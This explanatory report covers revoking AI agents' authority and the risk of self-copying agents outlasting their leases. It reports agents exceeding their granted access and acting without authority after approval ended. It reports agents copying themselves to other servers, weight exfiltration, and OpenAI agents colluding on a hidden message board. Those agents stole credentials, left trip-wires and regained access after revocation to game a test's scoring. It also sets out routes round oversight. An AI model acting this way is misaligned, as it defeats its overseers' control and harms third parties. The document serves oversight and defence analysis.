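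Installing the fence raises the lowest version number that the service accepts, so, unlike a plain fencing token, the fence works even if nobody has received a new permission.

Withdrawal takes as long as the slowest fence. If service i installs its fence a time f_i after the decision to withdraw access, and there are n services, then

withdrawal delay ≤ max(f_1, f_2, …, f_n)

If three services take one second, five seconds and two minutes to apply the fence, the old authority can start new actions for up to two minutes. Actions accepted during that time may finish after it ends. A service with no fence has no such limit unless its credentials or queued jobs expire.

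Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 cases with a simulated service on a local machine. In the main comparison, a worker program scheduled an action, acknowledged a request to cancel, and then attempted the action anyway. The service accepted the action in both cases that used cancellation alone, and also when the system made the cut but installed no fence. With a cut and a fence, the service refused the action in both cases. It also refused after a restart, and when another process had an outdated copy of the central record.

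A separately written checker agreed with all 17 expected results. It also rejected 44 altered records, even though the researchers had recalculated the digital fingerprints that would have revealed simple tampering. These results support the protocol's logic and this implementation of it, but the tests involved no outside company or real agent. The protocol could never confirm quiescence for a service that doesn't reveal its unfinished work and offers no fence or reliable expiry.

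### Checking permission when the action takes effect

A service can avoid some actions after permission has ended by checking permission just before it acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a new version of a program for release. Its owner approves the release, then withdraws approval. The program hasn't changed, so it passes a version-number check and the service releases it anyway.

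He examined 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the agent's action went beyond what the user had approved. In the other five, an approval still worked after something it depended on had changed, for example when someone had rewritten an approved script.

His remedy is to require a complete and current justification for the exact action at the moment it takes effect. A service that checks each fact separately could allow an action that no active approval covers. Suppose an owner approves a change to version 7 of a customer-support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the owner approves the change again but then withdraws the second approval. The service could still allow the change to version 8, because the first approval is active and the second names the current version.

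When approvals and tickets are on different services, neither service can easily check both at the same instant. The approval service therefore issues a short-lived reservation for one exact action. The ticket service uses up the reservation in the same step in which it makes the change, so the agent can't reuse the reservation.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would stop by themselves. He gave models from the GPT, Fable, Sonnet, Qwen and Gemma families 18 tasks and told them the rule about authorisation. When nobody notified them that an approval had changed, all five usually completed the task without authority, even when they could have looked up the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

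In a separate set of coding tasks, GPT, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish their work after losing permission. An ordinary service accepted all 12 attempts, while a protected service accepted none. In 11 of 12 cases where the agents were refused without advance notice, they published to a test site instead, which their instructions allowed and they had separate permission to use. The protected service's extra check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

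### Permanent effects of temporary permissions

Even perfect revocation doesn't undo what an agent has already done, such as sending an email, deleting a file or paying a bill. Zhu and Wang exclude rollback from their definition of quiescence and treat repair as a separate job that needs its own authorisation.

Revoking an agent's access can make its work harder to repair. If an agent loses write access halfway through moving customer records to a new database, it can't finish the move or put the records back. Someone else then needs a record of what the agent changed and permission to finish or reverse the move. Owners of long jobs should therefore plan for repair in advance, but they shouldn't delay an urgent revocation to do so.

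Some actions, such as publishing private code, can't be adequately undone. A shorter lease gives an agent fewer opportunities to take such an action but doesn't help once it has happened. If the consequences are serious enough, the owner should require approval each time.

### Legal revocation

Ending an agent's technical access also doesn't necessarily free its owner from deals it makes afterwards. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, explain that revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but under common law its ostensible authority may continue. A company that has presented an agent as its representative can remain bound to a supplier who deals with the agent in good faith, unaware of the revocation. The paper's proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would register each agent, link its credentials to legal agreements, and notify the other parties'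 systems of a revocation. A system that missed the notice would stop accepting the credential when it expired. AULA would also record when the legal authority ended and when the agent actually stopped, and contracts could specify who pays for losses in between. But AULA can enforce these rules only where the other parties use compatible systems, and whether a register entry counts as notice to people outside the contracts depends on legislation. The proposal lists practical testing among its open questions. If an agent made an unregistered copy of itself, the copy would have no credential to revoke. AULA participants would refuse to deal with it, but others still could.

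## Leases on a system that can copy itself (2024 to 2026)

A lease covers one running program, one machine or one credential. When it ends, somebody can stop that program, wipe that machine or reject that credential. The lease doesn't cover a copy of the program, so its end doesn't affect the copy. This mattered little in 1989, because a leftover copy of latex did nothing until a user ran it. But an AI agent might copy itself, start the copy and give it work.

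*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that an agent has to copy: the model's weights, the prompt that sets its task, and the harness, which is the program that connects the model to its tools. The agent also needs a machine that can run them.

### Four ways to outlast a lease

Suppose a company rents a server from noon on Monday until noon on Tuesday and uses it to run an agent built on an open-weight model. The hosting firm will wipe the server when the rental ends.

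The agent could copy its weights, harness and prompt to someone else's server. The copy would then keep running after the hosting firm wipes the rented server when the lease ends. Only the owner of the other server could turn the copy off, and the owner may not know it is there. A one-day lease is long enough to copy even a large model over a fast connection.

The agent could also start new instances while its lease is valid. Say the company has given it an account on a computing cluster until Tuesday, and it uses the account to start five more agents. Closing the account stops all six if they depend on it, but the five new agents keep running if the first has created separate accounts for them. LLD's rule of one running instance per lease would prevent this, but only for software in an enclave.

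Refusing to renew a lease doesn't help if the agent can return as another customer. With a stolen login or a false name, it could rent a second server from the same firm, which would unknowingly continue to serve the same agent.

The agent could also leave a task behind. Before noon on Tuesday, it stores its files online and schedules a job on another service to fetch and start them on Wednesday. Nothing is running on Tuesday afternoon, so an inspector who looked only for running agents would conclude that access had ended. Zhu and Wang's test for quiescence covers queued jobs and timers for this reason.

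### A model of leases that lead to more leases

A simple model can show when such a chain of leases would die out. It is an illustration, not an estimate of what any AI system can do. Let m be the average number of live leases that one lease leaves at the end of its term, counting a renewal as one. Starting from a single lease, the expected number after n terms is

m^n

| m | Expected leases after ten terms | Chance of lasting indefinitely |
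|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 31% |
| 1.5 | 58 | 58% |

The last column assumes that the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent random events. The chance q that all the leases eventually end is then the smallest solution of

q = e^(m(q − 1))

For m = 1.2, q is about 0.69, so a line of leases has a 31% chance of lasting indefinitely. If an agent starts with ten leases, the chance that at least one line lasts is 98%. If m is below 1, every line dies out, after an average of 1/(1 − m) leases in total. When m is 0.8, that average is five, so the agent still gets about five times as much use as the grantor intended.

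To see what a grantor can change, let r be the chance that it renews a lease, T the term in days, and λ the average number of new leases that each live lease leads to per day. Then m = r + λT, which is below 1 only if

T < (1 − r)/λ

With r = 0.9 and λ = 0.3, the term must be shorter than eight hours. One-day leases give an m of 1.2, and six-hour leases give 0.975. If the grantor renews automatically, 1 − r is zero and no term is short enough, so a shorter term helps only if the grantor refuses some renewals. With six-hour leases, the grantor also has to decide four times as often as with one-day leases, and may decide less carefully.

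The model also assumes that what happens to one lease doesn't affect the others, which is wrong if hosting firms act together. Suppose each lease leaves an average of 2 successors in a term when the firms work separately, and 0.4 when they share what they know and close the agent's accounts together. If the two kinds of term alternate, the average is still 1.2. But every pair of terms multiplies the expected number of leases by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so after ten terms it is 0.33, instead of the 6.2 that a constant average of 1.2 would give.

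Copies that shared money or warned one another could also raise m, while a shortage of suitable machines would lower it as the copies multiplied. A copy on a server whose owner never notices it has no term, and counts as a lease that is always renewed.

### What models have done in tests

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, described "rogue replication" in 2024 as a distinct threat in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Some developers have since given it less weight. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy at first listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category that doesn't hold up a model's release.

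The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for the separate skills a model needs to copy itself. Its benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 tasks that cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy on new machines and keeping it there. On 11 of these tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded over 60% of the time.

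Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping access to the machine. The institute judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, because the tasks were simplified and a real attempt would require completing several steps in a row undetected. An agent with an independent 60% chance of success at each of four steps would complete all four about 13% of the time.

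In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade published tests of the whole sequence. They prompted each agent to break into a server, copy a model onto it and start the model. The server ran a website in which the researchers had planted one easily exploited weakness. A run succeeded if the copied model answered requests. The table shows results for some of the models. The published headline figures exclude runs in which the agent refused the task, but the last column includes them.

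| Model doing the work | Model it copied | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

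The Qwen models copied themselves, but Claude and GPT copied an open-weight model because they had no access to their own weights. The 81% for Opus 4.6 is therefore evidence that it can install another developer's model on a badly protected server, not that it can copy itself.

In another demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy broke into the next server and started a new copy there. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first prompt. The researchers stopped the experiment after the third copy.

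This single successful chain doesn't show how often such chains succeed. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B, excluding refusals, 19% of attempts succeeded at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If the steps were independent, an agent with one attempt at each would complete all three in about one in a thousand runs.

The conditions also favoured the agents. The servers had no firewall for the website and no intrusion detection, and they stored login details in places where real websites rarely keep them. The researchers supplied the machines and told the agents where to find the target. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable chips.

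But a low success rate offers little protection if nobody shuts down the copies that already exist. An agent that always keeps its current machine and makes one attempt per term with a 6% chance of success has an m of 1.06, so the expected number of copies reaches about 18 after 50 terms.

By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no model try to copy itself without instructions. Air and colleagues cite several experiments in which models did try, but only in particular circumstances. In one, Claude 3 Opus copied its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, it did so in 0.5% of trials.

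80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses whether AI models could start unauthorised deployments inside AI companies, suggests why a model with no desire to survive might still take machines that nobody had granted it. Training rewards models for solving the problems they are given by whatever means they can find, and extra computing power might help.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

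In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, also took part.

In the test, each agent had to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. There are 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has solved, and some of them are probably impossible. Many agents given these tasks looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they could all reach an internal store of software packages and used it as a message board.

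In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the board and over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the test's scoring worked. They took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's report describes no agent copying model weights, though it doesn't state that none did. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, but the extent of the break-in was outside their remit. As far as the two reports show, the models ran on OpenAI's own computers throughout and controlled the outside machines from there. Air and colleagues mention an earlier case in which Claude Mythos Preview escaped a test environment, which they say also involved no transfer of weights. These incidents show that agents can get past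 the barriers around a test, but they are not evidence that a model has copied itself into the outside world.

The agents did exceed their access in other ways. They found 14 working logins of Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. They also tried to open new accounts, but OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had not seen any attempt succeed. OpenAI staff later removed 22 administrator accounts and six sets of running programs that models had created inside the company's own systems. OpenAI doesn't describe any of these as copies of a model.

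Wijk and colleagues describe automated "trip-wires" that some agents left behind, which sent information to the message board after those agents had stopped running. On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the software store. They did not need to keep a program running in the store, because they could create new credentials at any time.

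OpenAI had already tried revocation two weeks earlier. On 5 July, it discovered that agents had taken over the store, so it shut it down and revoked their credentials. It then rebuilt the store and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Revoking the old credentials did not fix flaws that OpenAI had not yet found, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again through the new store. A day later, they obtained year-long access tokens for the store.

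Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. Hugging Face could do this without knowing who or what the attackers were, because it controlled the machines they were using.

OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. By 23 July, it believed it had shut down everything that used the research model's family, but it then found another version, which had little traffic, and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI therefore took ten days to stop every version of a model on machines it controlled, and finding copies on other people's machines would presumably take longer.

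Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed several early signs. When one alert came on 27 June, the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a system that ends a test if nobody responds, which would work like a lease that staff had to renew.

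### Who could still stop a copy

Once a copy is running on an outside machine, the original grantor usually can't stop it. Others might be able to:

| Enforcement point | What it can do | What it has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting firms | Wipe the machine | Every firm with suitable chips, and private servers whose owners haven't noticed the copy |
| Payment and identity checks | Refuse a new lease | Stolen accounts, resellers, and people who rent machines for an agent |
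| Sealed weights | Withhold the key | Every machine that has ever held the model; no help with open-weight models |
| Licensed chips | Refuse the next licence | All suitable chips, including those already sold |
| Other online services | Reject the copy's requests | Every service that it could damage or earn money from |

Hosting firms have the most direct control. Air and colleagues list several signs these firms could look for, such as large file transfers, unusual activity on AI chips and network scanning. But ordinary AI companies can produce some of the same signs when they move large models and run them on rented chips. Each copy in the tests took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 industry report that Air and colleagues cite. A firm that relied on staff to investigate each case would be far too slow.

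Identity checks are meant to stop a copy before it gets a machine. RepliBench includes tasks in which a model has to pass financial services' identity checks and buy computing power, and obtaining money and computing power were among the stages where models did best. Identity checks also don't apply to a server that the agent has broken into.

Checks work much better if firms share their results. Suppose each firm detects a false identity 90% of the time, and an agent uses the same one to apply to 20 firms. If the firms decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is

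1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

If the first firm to refuse immediately warns all the others, the chance falls to 10%, because the first application decides the outcome. An agent with five false identities would still have a 41% chance. A shared list could also hurt honest customers, since anyone listed by mistake could lose access to every firm at once. Firms would need a quick way to correct errors, and entries could expire unless somebody renewed them.

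A chip licence would be less useful against a copy on a hacked server than against smuggled chips, because the server's owner has a valid licence and the copy would use it. Refusing to renew the licence would cut off the owner too, so a regulator that knew which server was affected would do better to tell the owner to delete the copy.

Lawmakers have focused on developers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the break-in as an example. The bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their models. Those means might have shortened OpenAI's ten-day shutdown, but they wouldn't work on a copy running on a machine the developer doesn't control.

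### Whether large models are too hard to move

Sceptics can reasonably argue that a copy of a leading model wouldn't spread far. Its developer guards the weights, and few servers on the internet have enough AI chips to run it. At the prices Air and colleagues give, renting two H100 chips, enough for Qwen3.5-122B, costs about $3,600 to $5,800 a month. At the same price per chip, the 13 chips needed for a trillion-parameter model would cost about $23,000 to $37,000 a month. A copy that can't earn or steal that much loses its machine when the next payment is due, which keeps m below 1.

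The main reply is that smaller models are improving quickly. Qwen3.6-27B has less than a quarter as many parameters as Qwen3.5-122B, but it copied itself more often. It runs on a single chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour, or about $700 to $1,400 a month. Air and colleagues add that it is small enough for some consumer hardware, so more machines will likely be able to host a copy.

They also suggest that a large model could avoid the problem by running a smaller one in its place, much as Opus 4.6 installed Qwen. However, the smaller model would be less capable and might not pursue the same aims. Losing control of it could still be harmful, but that is a different danger from the escape of a leading model.

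An agent could also move without its model's weights by copying only its harness and prompt and continuing to use a hosted model through a stolen API key. This is cheap and needs no AI chips, but the copy depends on the model's provider, which can revoke the key as soon as it notices the misuse.

The sceptics' case seems strong for the largest models in 2026, provided their weights stay secure. It is weaker for small open-weight models, and weaker still if a person wants the copies to spread. Someone who deliberately releases a self-copying agent can rent the first servers under a real name, pay the bills, and start again whenever a hosting firm shuts a copy down. Such a release faces fewer obstacles than an agent acting on its own initiative, and Air and colleagues treat the two as separate threats.
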